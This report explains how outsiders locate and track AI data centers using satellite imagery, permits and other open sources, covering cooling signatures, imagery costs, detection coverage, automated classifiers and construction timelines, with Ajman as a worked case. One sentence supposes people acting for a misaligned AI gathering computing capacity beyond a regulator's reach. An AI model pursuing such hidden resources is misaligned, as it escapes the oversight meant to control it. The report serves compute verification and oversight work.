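# Detecting data-center construction and operation by satellite and open-source intelligence

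## What can be seen of a data center from outside

An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that are filled with chips specialized for AI and share an operator or hardware owner. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of the largest ones, counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one site, even if no network connects them. The biggest sites can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city and cost tens of billions of dollars, but their owners publish little about them. To learn where these sites are, how large they are and whether they are running, outsiders rely on satellite images and on open-source intelligence, meaning conclusions drawn from material anyone can lawfully get, such as permits, news, company filings, trade records and commercial imagery.

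### Why the machinery stands outdoors

The halls contain racks, which are cabinets a little over 2 m tall that hold the chips and their memory and network equipment. Nvidia's NVL72 rack fits 72 AI chips onto about half a square metre of floor and draws more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

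Chips do no mechanical work, so virtually all the electricity they use turns into heat, which has to leave the building as fast as the electricity comes in. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the heat from the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 10 megawatts (MW).

In modern sites, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it to machines outside. One common kind, the air-cooled chiller, is a box with many small fans that blow the heat into the air. The other, the cooling tower, has a few large fans and removes heat by evaporating water. Both need open air, and a building this hot cannot just blow its heat out through the walls, so the machines stand in rows along the building or on its roof. An operator could instead pour the hot water into a river, but that harms wildlife and American law regulates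 it.

Backup generators, usually diesel, and the gas turbines at sites that generate their own power are also outdoors, because they need air and an exhaust. A substation, which steps down high-voltage electricity for the site, is usually an open yard in the United States. In China and the United Arab Emirates it is often inside a plain building, though cables may still reveal it.

Amazon's standard cloud building has no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as racks get hotter. Pictures of a finished building also don't show the chips, who is using them, or what they are used for.

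### Power and computing capacity

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes what cooling, power conversion and lighting draw. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power. Operators usually report average PUE, but an outside observer mostly needs peak PUE, the ratio of maximum facility power to maximum IT power. Peak PUE tends to be slightly higher because cooling draws the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for large operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others, unless it has better evidence.

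Epoch AI's 96 listed sites have a total of 15.1 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, or 1.3 times as much. At that ratio, a site with 100 MW of IT power needs 130 MW at full load. It will seldom draw that much, since average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, or 78 to 104 MW for this site.

Computing capacity is measured here in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100 chip at 8-bit precision, about 2 quadrillion operations per second. The number that 100 MW can support depends on the chips. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1.11 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW of IT power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI company Anthropic, has 818,000 on 1,037 MW. At the Memphis ratio the 100 MW site would hold about 118,000 H100-equivalents, and at the Indiana ratio about 79,000.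 An observer who knows the site's exact power but guesses the wrong chip can therefore misjudge its computing capacity by a factor of 1.5.

Announcements often confuse these quantities. When a company advertises "a gigawatt", it may mean the power used by the chips, the servers around them, all the IT equipment or the whole facility, which are Epoch AI's four nested categories of power use. The difference is large because less than half of an AI data center's power goes to the chips themselves, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026).

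### Pictures from above

Most of the work uses optical imagery, which is made from reflected sunlight. Its resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. The Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth's land surface every five days, according to the European Space Agency (ESA). Their sharpest images have a resolution of 10 m and are free to download. They can show land clearing, new buildings and finished roofs, but they are too coarse to show cooling equipment. The cooling-tower fans at Google's data center in Omaha are 5.5 m across, so each one fills about a quarter of a Sentinel-2 pixel. In an image with 30 cm resolution, each fan is 18 pixels wide, and an analyst can count the fans.

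An observer needs commercial satellite images to make out the parts of a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives 50 cm as the coarsest useful resolution, and Epoch AI wants 30 cm or better to count the small fans on chillers. Airbus advertises daily 30 cm images of any place on Earth from its two Pléiades Neo satellites. Google Earth shows sharp commercial images for free, but users cannot choose the date.

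A buyer can order an old picture from an archive or pay a satellite operator to photograph a chosen place, which is called tasking. Land Info's *Imagery Pricing* (2026), a reseller's price list, offers 50 cm pictures at $12.50 per square kilometre from the archive and $21.25 new. Land Info's *Buying Satellite Imagery* lists 30 cm pictures at $45 from the archive and $65 new. The minimum order for a new high-resolution picture is 25 or 50 square kilometres, depending on the list, while the whole site of OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, covers 3.5 square kilometres. One new 30 cm picture of one site therefore costs roughly $1,600 to $3,300, and the seller adds 80% in some high-demand regions.

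Optical satellites can't photograph the ground at night or through cloud. Land Info's standard terms allow up to 15% cloud in a new picture, and a customer who wants a clearer one pays more. A satellite can pass over a rainy region every day for a long time without taking a useful picture. Sellers also make older pictures more readily available than recent ones, so a researcher on a small budget often has to use pictures from the previous season.

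Thermal infrared imagery records the heat that surfaces emit, by day or night. The British company SatVu put the relevant satellite, HotSat-2, into commercial service only on June 29, 2026, with a resolution of 3.5 m (SatNews, 2026). UP42's marketplace listing, *SatVu*, advertises daily revisits and scenes of 4.5 by 3.5 km. A new scene costs twice as many of the marketplace's credits as an archived one. Cloud is a problem for this sensor too.

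Before HotSat-2 launched, SatVu said its thermal images would show when a data center turns on its cooling and when a substation starts to give off heat (Payload, *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*). The sample image, taken by an earlier satellite whose camera had failed, showed a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, so heat alone may not reveal whether a site is a data center or a cryptocurrency mine.

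Radar imagery, made from reflected radio pulses, works through cloud and darkness. SkyWatch, the seller that Epoch AI mostly uses, lists an Airbus radar satellite with a resolution of 25 cm. In August 2025, another reseller, SkyFi (2025), listed half-metre radar scenes of 5 by 5 km from the operator ICEYE at $450 from the archive and $2,200 to $3,675 new. Image quality is a bigger obstacle than price. Radar pictures are grainy and have no color, so they can show that a large building has gone up during a cloudy season but are poor for telling a chiller from another metal box. The Federation of American Scientists leaves their value for data centers to future research.

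*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the exhaust of the gas plant that feeds Colossus 2, using TEMPO, a NASA instrument that maps air pollution hourly. Each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 km, which is too coarse to pick out a building but can show that something nearby is burning a lot of gas. TEMPO covers the contiguous United States, so it can't help find a hidden site elsewhere.

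Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than any of these satellites and can take them from the side, but they need access to the airspace. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that a government with something to hide can refuse an overflight, whereas a satellite needs no permission from the state below.

### Sources that are not pictures

Permits are often the richest of these sources, because air-quality permit applications list each backup generator and its capacity. Company statements give dates and sizes, though companies have an obvious motive to make their projects look good. Utilities publish more than one might expect. The Memphis utility outlined two substations on a Google Earth image of the first Colossus site and gave their capacities as 8 and 150 MW. Analysts can also use trade and supplier records to trace chips, chillers and generators. Workers are another source of information.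 Stargate Abilene had around 3,000 on site in July 2025, employed by several organizations, and nobody can vet them all.

These sources work best in the United States. Many other countries put few or no permits online, so detecting data centers there depends more on imagery.

### Who looks, and why

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, a research firm, both work from satellite images. Epoch AI publishes its estimates, while SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies that want forecasts of construction and energy use. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organization long known for studying nuclear sites by satellite, has published a guide to reading the images. Newspapers also find sites; the New York Times alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi. Intelligence agencies surely use their own satellites and informants to look for data centers as well, but their capabilities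 beyond the public methods are not publicly known.

Grid planners need to know how much load data centers will add, and when. Governments that restrict the export of advanced chips want to know where the chips end up. Proposed international agreements to limit the most dangerous AI development usually work by controlling the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of such an agreement into three jobs: monitoring declared data centers, keeping new chips from being diverted, and finding undeclared capacity. They expect the third to fail first as smaller amounts of computing become enough to matter. That failure would also undermine the other two, because inspectors who cannot find hidden sites can monitor only what the parties choose to show them.

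Chips give off the same heat no matter who controls them, so a regulator could also use this search to look for computing capacity gathered out of its reach by a company, a criminal group, or people acting for a misaligned AI (one pursuing aims its developers never intended).

### Visible, noticed, identified, believed

Saying that a data center "can be seen from space" can mean any of four things. The site is visible if its traces appear in an existing image. Someone notices it by looking at that image and marking the place as worth attention. Someone identifies it by establishing that it is an AI data center and not a warehouse, a factory or a cryptocurrency mine; mistaking one of those for an AI data center is a false positive. Others then have to believe the identification, at least enough to act on it.

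A construction site can be visible for months without being noticed, as appears to have happened with the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates. A picture from May 3, 2024 shows fenced construction yards and white storage units on the site, more than five months before the builder, Khazna, announced the project on October 15. The Federation of American Scientists' account gives no sign that an outsider picked out the site during that time. The Federation's analyst studied the early pictures afterwards, already knowing where to look. Nobody checks everywhere, partly because of the cost. One new picture of 100,000 square kilometres, about the area of Iceland, at 50 cm resolution would cost $2.1 million at Land Info's list price.

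Epoch AI writes that the location of a large AI data center is hard to hide because the cooling systems are so big. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even very large ones from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. The two claims are mostly compatible, since Epoch AI's holds best for someone already studying a sharp picture of the right place, and the Federation's for someone searching a whole country.

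*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates satellite images as ready to use for detecting data-center construction but unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. Cooling equipment helps identify them because AI racks produce much more heat, but for many sites, proof that the chips are AI chips will have to come from a document or a person.

In spring 2025, a chartered aircraft photographed 35 gas turbines at the first Colossus site in Memphis, where the permits on offer had covered 15. Residents complained, and the owner began removing the extra turbines. The evidence was easy to believe because anyone could count the turbines and compare the total with a public number. A secret site in an uncooperative country has no such number, and its government can always say that the building is something else. For that case, *Verifying International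 Agreements on AI* (2025) combines satellite and infrared images with inspections of the suspect site, which an outside observer cannot order.

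## Finding a site that nobody has announced

An observer can find an unannounced data center in two ways. One is to follow a lead, such as a news story, a land sale or a rumor, to a place and look for the building there. The other is to search a whole region without knowing whether it contains a site. Public researchers mostly work from leads, because a good one narrows the search from a country to a county before they look at any satellite images.

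### From a lead to a building

Epoch AI gets its leads from company announcements, news outlets, social media, other people's databases and its own earlier list of large chip clusters, which included Stargate Abilene. The Federation of American Scientists names several such databases, including Data Center Map, Baxtel and an atlas from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, and warns that their completeness and accuracy vary.

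Often a lead gives only a city or county. The analysts then search the area by eye in Google Earth and free Sentinel-2 images. They found Amazon's buildings in Mississippi this way, after reading that the company had data centers somewhere in Madison County. They saw a big patch of freshly cleared land in an image of a large part of the county, then zoomed in and found buildings that could have been data centers. The design matched that of an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

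That last comparison was important because Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, so an analyst who looked only for cooling equipment might have missed it. The comparison was possible because Amazon repeats its designs. With an unfamiliar builder, the analysts would have had to look for the general signs of a data center, which are cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

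If Epoch AI's analysts can't find the site by eye, they go back to searching documents, using AI tools to look for ones that mention the project. A permit application often gives them a more precise address.

Even an address may not be enough to identify a data center. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) takes addresses from vendors' records, matches each one to a building outline in the public map OpenStreetMap, and then checks an aerial or satellite image to see whether the building could plausibly be a very large data center. Some addresses are out of date, others belong to a different building on the same campus, and some sites are too new to appear on the map or in the image.

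A confirmed site can also lead to the discovery of others nearby. While Epoch AI was looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites that it had not known about. This was lucky but also a little worrying, because a team that tracks data centers for a living found sites belonging to two of the world's largest companies only by accident.

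### How much a skilled search misses

Epoch AI estimates its own coverage, which gives a rough measure of what a good open search leaves out. It adds up the computing capacity at the sites in its database and divides this by the capacity of all the AI chips that manufacturers have sold:

coverage = computing capacity at listed sites ÷ computing capacity of all AI chips sold

The useful part is the denominator. It comes from chip sales, so it includes chips in buildings that nobody has found.

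In November 2025 the share was an estimated 15%, a figure that 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted from the group's website. By December 3, 2026 it was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide because both the numerator and the denominator are estimates. Epoch AI has to infer the chips at most sites from the site's power and its owner's likely purchases.

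So the database is missing between 21% and 70% of the world's AI computing capacity. Not all of that capacity is hidden. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and it has not yet worked through every site it could find. Some chips have also been sold but not yet installed, a lag that Epoch AI assumes is about three months. The database's coverage rose from 15% to 46% in 13 months, which suggests that much of the earlier gap was findable, although part of the rise may come from listed sites filling up with chips. The missing share is therefore closer to an upper bound on what a skilled search misses than to an estimate of it. That bound is still high, because the best-documented public effort has not located about half of the world's AI chips.

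Sites under 100 MW probably make up a larger share of the missing capacity than of the listed capacity. The 96 listed sites average 157 MW of IT power. Big projects attract reporters and leave large marks on the ground, and Epoch AI researches sites mostly in order of computing capacity, largest first. Researching twenty 50 MW sites takes far more work than researching one 1,000 MW site and adds the same coverage. Outside the United States, the group accepts smaller sites to get a more balanced map of the world. The Federation of American Scientists notes that smaller data centers can occupy existing buildings, so there may be no cleared land or new roof to notice.

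There are many smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. This is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese facilities. Most of these sites may hold few or no AI chips, but an observer has to check each one to know.

Even the United States has no agreed count of data centers. In *There's an awful lot we don't know about data centers*, the journalist Yglesias (2026) describes dropping a planned article because he couldn't find out how many had been built in 2025. Someone who works on data center deals at a major technology company told him that the company's own team, which has money and a strong commercial reason to find out, knows only approximately what its competitors are doing.

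### How long American projects stayed quiet

Developers in the United States often try to keep their plans secret, so their projects test how well ordinary commercial secrecy works. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 data-center proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. In a separate study, the sociologist Eric Bonds found such agreements in 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers, and he thinks the true number is higher.

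In March 2025, three men offered a farmer in Mason County, Kentucky, $10 million for 250 acres. They would not name the company or say what it wanted to build. Five months later, local officials said at a public meeting that a developer was considering the county for a data center. The regional electricity cooperative's records from July already showed a new customer asking for transmission upgrades to serve a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. The company's name was still secret at the end of October, but an outsider who read the utility records could have learned the project's purpose and size.

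In Farmington, Minnesota, planning went on for six months before residents knew the project was a data center, according to an environmental group there. The group's chief executive told Kainz that cities often avoid the words "data center" in their environmental reviews. A simple keyword search would miss those reviews.

The backer of "Project Blue", a $3.6 billion proposal outside Tucson, Arizona, stayed secret for longer. A 2023 county memo identified it as Amazon Web Services, but the public didn't learn this until July 2025, at least a year and a half later, through a leak to the local outlet Arizona Luminaria. In Saint Charles, Missouri, the company behind the 440-acre "Project Cumulus" withdrew after residents revolted, without ever identifying itself.

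A project's existence, purpose and owner thus became public at different times, with the owner last. The public learned of these projects through neighbors, officials, leaked memos and public records during planning, before there was any construction for a satellite to photograph.

These cases are limited evidence. Kainz could only write about secrets that had at least partly failed, so the sample leaves out any project that stayed secret until it was finished. The exposures also depended on public meetings, records laws and a local press, which a secretive state may not have. The developers also weren't trying very hard by the standards of a state secret. The industry says the agreements are meant to keep plans from competitors, and in Mason County alone 20 residents received offers for their land.

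### Searching a country blind

Suppose there is no lead, and the observer has to search a country of 500,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Spain. At Land Info's list prices, one complete set of sharp pictures would cost:

| Images | Price per square km | One pass over the country |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2, 10 m | free | $0 |
| 50 cm, from the archive | $12.50 | $6.3 million |
| 50 cm, new | $21.25 | $10.6 million |
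| 30 cm, from the archive | $45 | $22.5 million |
| 30 cm, new | $65 | $32.5 million |

A government could afford this, perhaps at a bulk discount, but it would get only one look at each place, and a builder could break ground the week after. New 50 cm images every month would cost about $128 million a year. Sentinel-2 images the same area every five days, and its images are free.

Khazna announced a footprint of 100,000 square metres for its 100 MW data center in Ajman. In the free images, which have 10 m pixels, a building that size fills about 1,000 pixels, or a block of 25 by 40 if it measures 250 by 400 m. An analyst would easily see the block, but it could just as well be a warehouse.

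This makes false positives the main problem. Suppose the country has 20,000 large roofs, and a screen of the free images has a specificity of 99%, meaning it correctly clears 99% of the roofs that are not data centers. It wrongly flags the other 1%, or 200 roofs. If there is one secret site and the screen catches it, the analyst has 201 flagged roofs, and more than 99% of them are false positives.

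Still, 201 places are far easier to check than a country. New 30 cm pictures of all of them would cost $330,000 to $650,000, depending on the minimum order, or about 1 to 2% of the price of covering the whole country at that resolution. An analyst who spent half an hour on each place could check them all in two and a half weeks. If the screen's specificity fell to 95%, however, there would be 1,000 false positives, and the pictures would cost $1.6 million to $3.3 million.

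Some of the flagged roofs would also belong to data centers that are neither secret nor AI-related, or to cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 such mines in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW. Sharper images will not always distinguish these sites from secret AI data centers.

An analyst who has ruled out a building doesn't need to check it again until something changes, so later passes can concentrate on new construction, which is also plentiful. *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023) describes a US intelligence research program called SMART, whose annotators marked more than 28,500 building sites in regions covering 183,000 square kilometres. If these span the same seven and a half years as the program's main dataset,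 a country of 500,000 square kilometres with the same density would have about 10,000 new building sites a year. Most would be far smaller than a large data center, since the program counted anything above 8,000 square metres. A sparsely populated country would have many fewer sites.

An observer can also narrow the search area. *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026) uses the locations of existing sites to infer where new ones are physically feasible. A searcher could use the same approach to decide where to begin, such as near high-capacity power lines or in places where data centers already cluster, like China's computing hubs. The approach works only to the extent that the hidden builder has the same needs as commercial builders. A site that generates its own power, for example, may not need the grid connection that the approach assumes.

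### Automated detection

A computer can do the first screening of satellite images. Researchers have tried to recognize data centers automatically for at least a decade. In *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained classifiers using only 79 scenes from the Landsat 8 satellite, whose color images have a resolution of 30 m.

Searches of whole countries already work for other kinds of buildings. *Mapping Industrial Poultry Operations at Scale with Deep Learning and Aerial Imagery* describes a search for poultry barns across the continental United States, in which neural networks processed 42 terabytes of aerial images with 1 m resolution. A US government program supplies the images, and the country has a great many barns to train the networks on. Someone looking for a secret data center abroad would have neither advantage. Filtering out false positives also takes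 substantial work after the computing is done, according to *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a world map of solar and wind plants made from satellite images.

In the most informative test on data centers, *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026), Guthrie, Oughton and colleagues collected 18,756 Sentinel-2 and radar image tiles from around the world, each 600 m across and centered on a piece of infrastructure tagged in OpenStreetMap. They trained seven existing image models to sort the tiles into types, such as airports, power plants and data centers. To stop a model from scoring well by memorizing a neighborhood, they divided the globe into 200 by 200 km blocks and used separate blocks for training and testing.

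The best model, DINOv3, reached an F1 score of 77.6% on data centers, compared with 51.8% for a small network trained from scratch. F1 combines precision, the share of the model's "data center" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of real data centers that it finds. If the two were equal, DINOv3 would miss about 22% of the data centers, and about 22% of its "data center" labels would be wrong. DINOv3 was first trained on ordinary web photographs, not satellite images, and it lost little of its overall accuracy when the researchers gave it only 30% of the training tiles. This is encouraging for a target with few known examples to train on.

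A score of 77.6% at 10 m resolution is better than one might expect, but the test was much easier than a blind search. Every tile had a known facility in the middle, and none showed the warehouses, factories or empty fields that a searcher has to reject. The model had to tell a data center from an airport, so its false positive rate among 20,000 large roofs could be far higher than 1%. The labels also come from volunteers and include ordinary data centers as well as AI ones. Substations would not help much at this resolution either. The best scores for the different types were between 33% and 46%, partly because the types look alike and the volunteers often mislabel them.

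Public search tools are getting easier to use. In November 2026, Earth Genome used its *Quick tech note* page to announce a trial version of monthly search in Earth Index, which works with embeddings, or numerical summaries of small image tiles. The note discusses using embeddings from Google's AlphaEarth model. In the test by Guthrie and colleagues, a simple classifier built on those embeddings scored 46.8% on data centers. That might be good enough to suggest places to look, but the list would need a lot of checking.

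Another approach is to detect construction first and determine the building's purpose later. SMART aimed to do this. Goldberg and colleagues describe 25 regions in which annotators marked building sites and their phases, with eight withheld from the developers for testing. Government lists of construction projects were often incomplete or inaccessible, so the annotators had to find the sites in old Google Earth images.

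*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for the program that works much like the two-step search above. First, it scores each 10 m pixel for signs of construction, outlines the high-scoring areas and discards any smaller than 7,200 square metres or larger than 8 square kilometres. Then it examines the remaining areas at 2 m resolution and rejects those that show neither site preparation nor active building. Over 18 months, its detection scores rose in the withheld regions as well as in the training regions.

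Two of its settings could make it find data centers late or miss them. For the first step, the team merged each satellite's pictures into one image per year, so construction could be well under way before a site stood out. The upper size limit could also exclude the largest campuses, such as Meta's planned Hyperion site, which will cover an area almost as big as Manhattan. Both settings are easy to change, though a shorter averaging period would let in more cloud and cause more false alarms. A harder problem is that SMART counts factories, warehouses, hospitals and apartment blocks as finds just as good as data centers. The program's manager, Jack Cooper, told IARPA, the agency that funds it, that automated search of huge areas "won't ever be perfect" and that its value lies in freeing analysts for closer work.

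Software can also help with closer inspection. The Utah Geospatial Resource Center (2023) scanned aerial images of the state with TowerScout, a detector that health investigators use to find cooling towers during outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease. A similar detector could rank the flagged roofs by their cooling equipment, although many other large buildings have cooling towers and some data centers have none.

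In the benchmark by Guthrie and colleagues, a model picks data centers out of a set of known facilities using free images, so the Federation of American Scientists' description of automated detection as "primarily conceptual" looks somewhat dated. The Federation's doubt about finding sites from scratch is harder to dismiss. It does not rule out a two-step search, in which free images narrow the list of candidates and sharper images identify the data centers. But nobody seems to have published a test of the whole process, from free images of an entire country to a confirmed data center that the searchers had not been told about. The accidental finds in New Albany come closest, but the analysts there were already looking at the right business park.

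## Confirming that a building is a data center and following its construction

A data hall is usually the largest building on its site, with a flat or gently sloping roof in white or a pale color that reflects sunlight. Modern warehouses look much the same, so an analyst with a list of large roofs has to identify the data centers by the equipment on and around each building.

### Three features in combination

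Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. Each is common on its own. A factory may have its own substation and cooling towers, and a hospital has generators. But few buildings other than data centers turn nearly all their electricity into heat and also have to keep running through a power cut. A cryptocurrency mine gives off as much heat and also needs a substation, but it can stop when the power fails, so its owner has much less reason to buy generators.

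From above, cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top, and the fans sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers are grouped in clusters, and their fans are distinct at 50 cm resolution, while the smaller fans on chillers need 30 cm. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so at sites that use them an analyst may see only the cooling towers.

Backup generators are pale boxes in evenly spaced rows along the hall. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes them from chillers by their lack of fans. This requires an image sharp enough to show a chiller's fans, so an analyst could confuse the two at 50 cm resolution, although the generators' exhaust stacks sometimes help tell them apart. Gas turbines that supply a site's main power are larger, with round exhaust stacks, and usually stand in neat rows facing the same way.

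An American substation is a gray slab with boxes, thin steel frames and cables on it. The boxes are transformers, which change the voltage. A similar yard without transformers is a switchyard, which only reroutes power. The substation may be the last of the three features to appear, because some operators run on their own gas turbines at first and connect to the grid later.

Backup generators are becoming a weaker clue. Operators have often bought enough to power the whole site at peak load, but Epoch AI finds that backup capacity sometimes falls far below peak power, increasingly so at the largest AI data centers. A short row of generators is therefore poor evidence against a very large site. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for the three features together, so an analyst can't quantify the confidence they give.

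### Lookalikes and exceptions

Warehouses are the easiest lookalike to rule out. If a building has trucks and loading bays around its edges and no other equipment, the Federation treats it as a warehouse. A factory is harder to rule out because it may have both cooling equipment and a substation. In that case, the analyst has to rely on the generators or on documents.

A warehouse can also become a data center. SpaceXAI's first Colossus site in Memphis is a converted warehouse, according to the SemiAnalysis article *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A conversion involves no land clearing, new foundations or new roof, the changes that free images show best. An analyst who has ruled out a warehouse would have to notice chillers and substations going up around it to catch the conversion.

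The indoor substations in the Gulf and China are harder to recognize. The Federation suggests that builders in hot, dry countries put them indoors to control the temperature. If the cables also run underground, the analyst has one fewer feature to look for.

The opposite mistake is to count equipment that belongs to somebody else. A substation beside a data hall may serve the factory next door. At the Ajman data center, the local utility's white-roofed power station stood northwest of the site when work began. Images alone do not show whom the station supplies, although the utility is to provide most of the data center's electricity.

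Amazon's standard halls have no obvious fans, but their generators are visible. The Federation points them out in an October 2025 picture of the site in Madison County, Mississippi. An analyst who sees the generators, a substation and the familiar Amazon design can be fairly confident that the building is a data center. A hall without obvious fans from an unknown builder would be much harder to identify.

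Experts can misidentify cooling equipment even when it is clearly visible. Epoch AI initially mistook the machines at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for cooling towers, so its model estimated the building's capacity at 1.5 GW, about four times Epoch's current estimate. The analysts recognized that this was unrealistic for the building's size and later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers. Either type of machine is evidence of a data center, so the mistake did not affect the identification, but if uncaught it would have made the capacity estimate far too high.

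### From cleared land to commissioning

A building under construction is often easier to identify than a finished one, because an analyst can see its parts being installed. The Federation lists eight stages of construction. The last column of the table below is inferred from the kinds of images that the Federation's analyst and Epoch AI use to track those stages.

| Stage | What appears from above | Image needed |
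|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare ground, fenced yards, new roads | 10 m, free |
| Laying out the halls | Outline of the site and buildings | 10 m for the outline, sharper for detail |
| Foundations | Slabs, sometimes with marks for rows of racks | 50 cm |
| Steel frame | Thin beams and their shadows | 50 cm |
| Roof | One large, even surface | 10 m, free |
| Cladding | Little, since the walls face sideways | A view from an angle |
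| Cooling and power equipment | Chillers, towers, generators, substation | 50 cm, or 30 cm for chiller fans |
| Commissioning | Almost nothing | Thermal images or documents |

Free images show the start of construction and the roof well, but the stages between and after poorly. An image of the foundation stage is worth buying, because this may be the only time the inside of the building is visible from above. The Federation thinks an analyst could use the foundations to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold. If nobody bought an image at the time, an archive may still have one.

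An image also shows only whether a change happened before or after it was taken. If the ground is untouched on March 1 and bare on June 1, clearing began sometime in those three months. Sharp images of a given site are sporadic, so the gaps can be long. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, to allow for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, the analysts wait for evidence of it before counting the building as operating.

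Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin shows how rough that rule is. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* dates the start of land clearing for the first building to July 14, 2023. By September 26, 2025, the building's cooling equipment and generators looked complete from above. Microsoft said it became operational 202 days later, on April 16, 2026. In those 202 days, an observer with excellent images could have mistaken the building for a working data center.

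### How long a build takes

Published build times differ partly because they are measured from different starting points. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivery. The Federation gives 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning for most data centers. The data firm Sightline Climate puts a typical build at 12 to 18 months, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Satellites can only be used to time a build from the clearing of the land. For that period, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years, based on Epoch AI's data. Fairwater's first building took 33 months.

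Small American projects can go faster. The developer DataOne promised the first 50 MW of a New Jersey campus for the AI cloud company Nebius in four months, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that it took 10 or 11. The shell went up remarkably fast, but the mechanical and electrical work was slower. In September 2025 an executive said the 50 MW building was about to be delivered, but pictures showed only enough chillers for 25 MW being installed on the roof. The second batch was still being installed on December 15.

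SemiAnalysis dates the first 25 MW to about October based on the installed chillers, but that may be too early. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by the satellite-analysis company SynMax, describes the company flying a thermal camera over a 50 MW hall at Vineland, New Jersey, apparently on the same campus. The hall had a reported startup date of October 2025, and cooling units covered its roof, but all of them were cold.

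Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing for the first two buildings near Abu Dhabi to June 2025 and projects 200 MW in December 2026, 18 months later, but the newest image behind that projection is from November 2025. The plan for the rest of the campus has also changed. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the country is replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites, after Iran named the campus as a target. Epoch AI still projects a full gigawatt by January 2028, but observers may have to look for some of that capacity at smaller sites elsewhere.

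China is the fastest of the three. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) report in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, also from SemiAnalysis, that Chinese builders routinely deliver 100 MW facilities in under 12 months. They attribute this speed to the absence of power constraints, labor shortages and public protests. Modular construction, in which factories make large sections of the building and its equipment, is also standard there. SemiAnalysis sells the database behind this claim, but the database tracks more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building, and few outsiders have looked as closely.

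If the last 150 days of a 12-month build are indoor work, an observer has only about seven months to see the ground, foundations and frame exposed. Prefabricated parts could lengthen or shorten that period. Because GeoWATCH uses yearly merged images, it might not flag such a site until it is finished.

### The Ajman data center, date by date

Khazna's data center in Ajman is the best public example of an analyst checking a builder's statements against images. Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. The image interpretations below are from the Federation.

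| Date | In the picture | From Khazna |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced yards and storage units | No announcement yet |
| October 14–15, 2024 | Outline of the site, with a dark line of disturbed ground | Ground broken, completion in 15 months, operation by the third quarter of 2025 |
| November 16, 2024 | The dark line is the start of a paved road | |
| April 3, 2025 | Foundations unfinished, bare ground to the east | |
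| April 21, 2025 | No picture | "Steel structures" complete, first phase due December 2026 |
| May 28 and June 10, 2025 | A dark layer with paler slabs on top of it | |
| August 22, 2025 | Thin metal framework nearly finished, east end still exposed | |
| November 13, 2025 | Roof well advanced | |

A free image from the day before the October 2024 claim was enough to confirm that Khazna had broken ground. The schedule was less convincing, because G42 promised both completion in 15 months and operation by the third quarter of 2025 in *Khazna Announces the UAE’s First AI-Optimized Data Center* (2024), but 15 months from October 2024 is January 2026. The dates are consistent if Khazna meant to open some halls before finishing the rest, or if it was counting from about June 2024, soon after the fenced yards appear.

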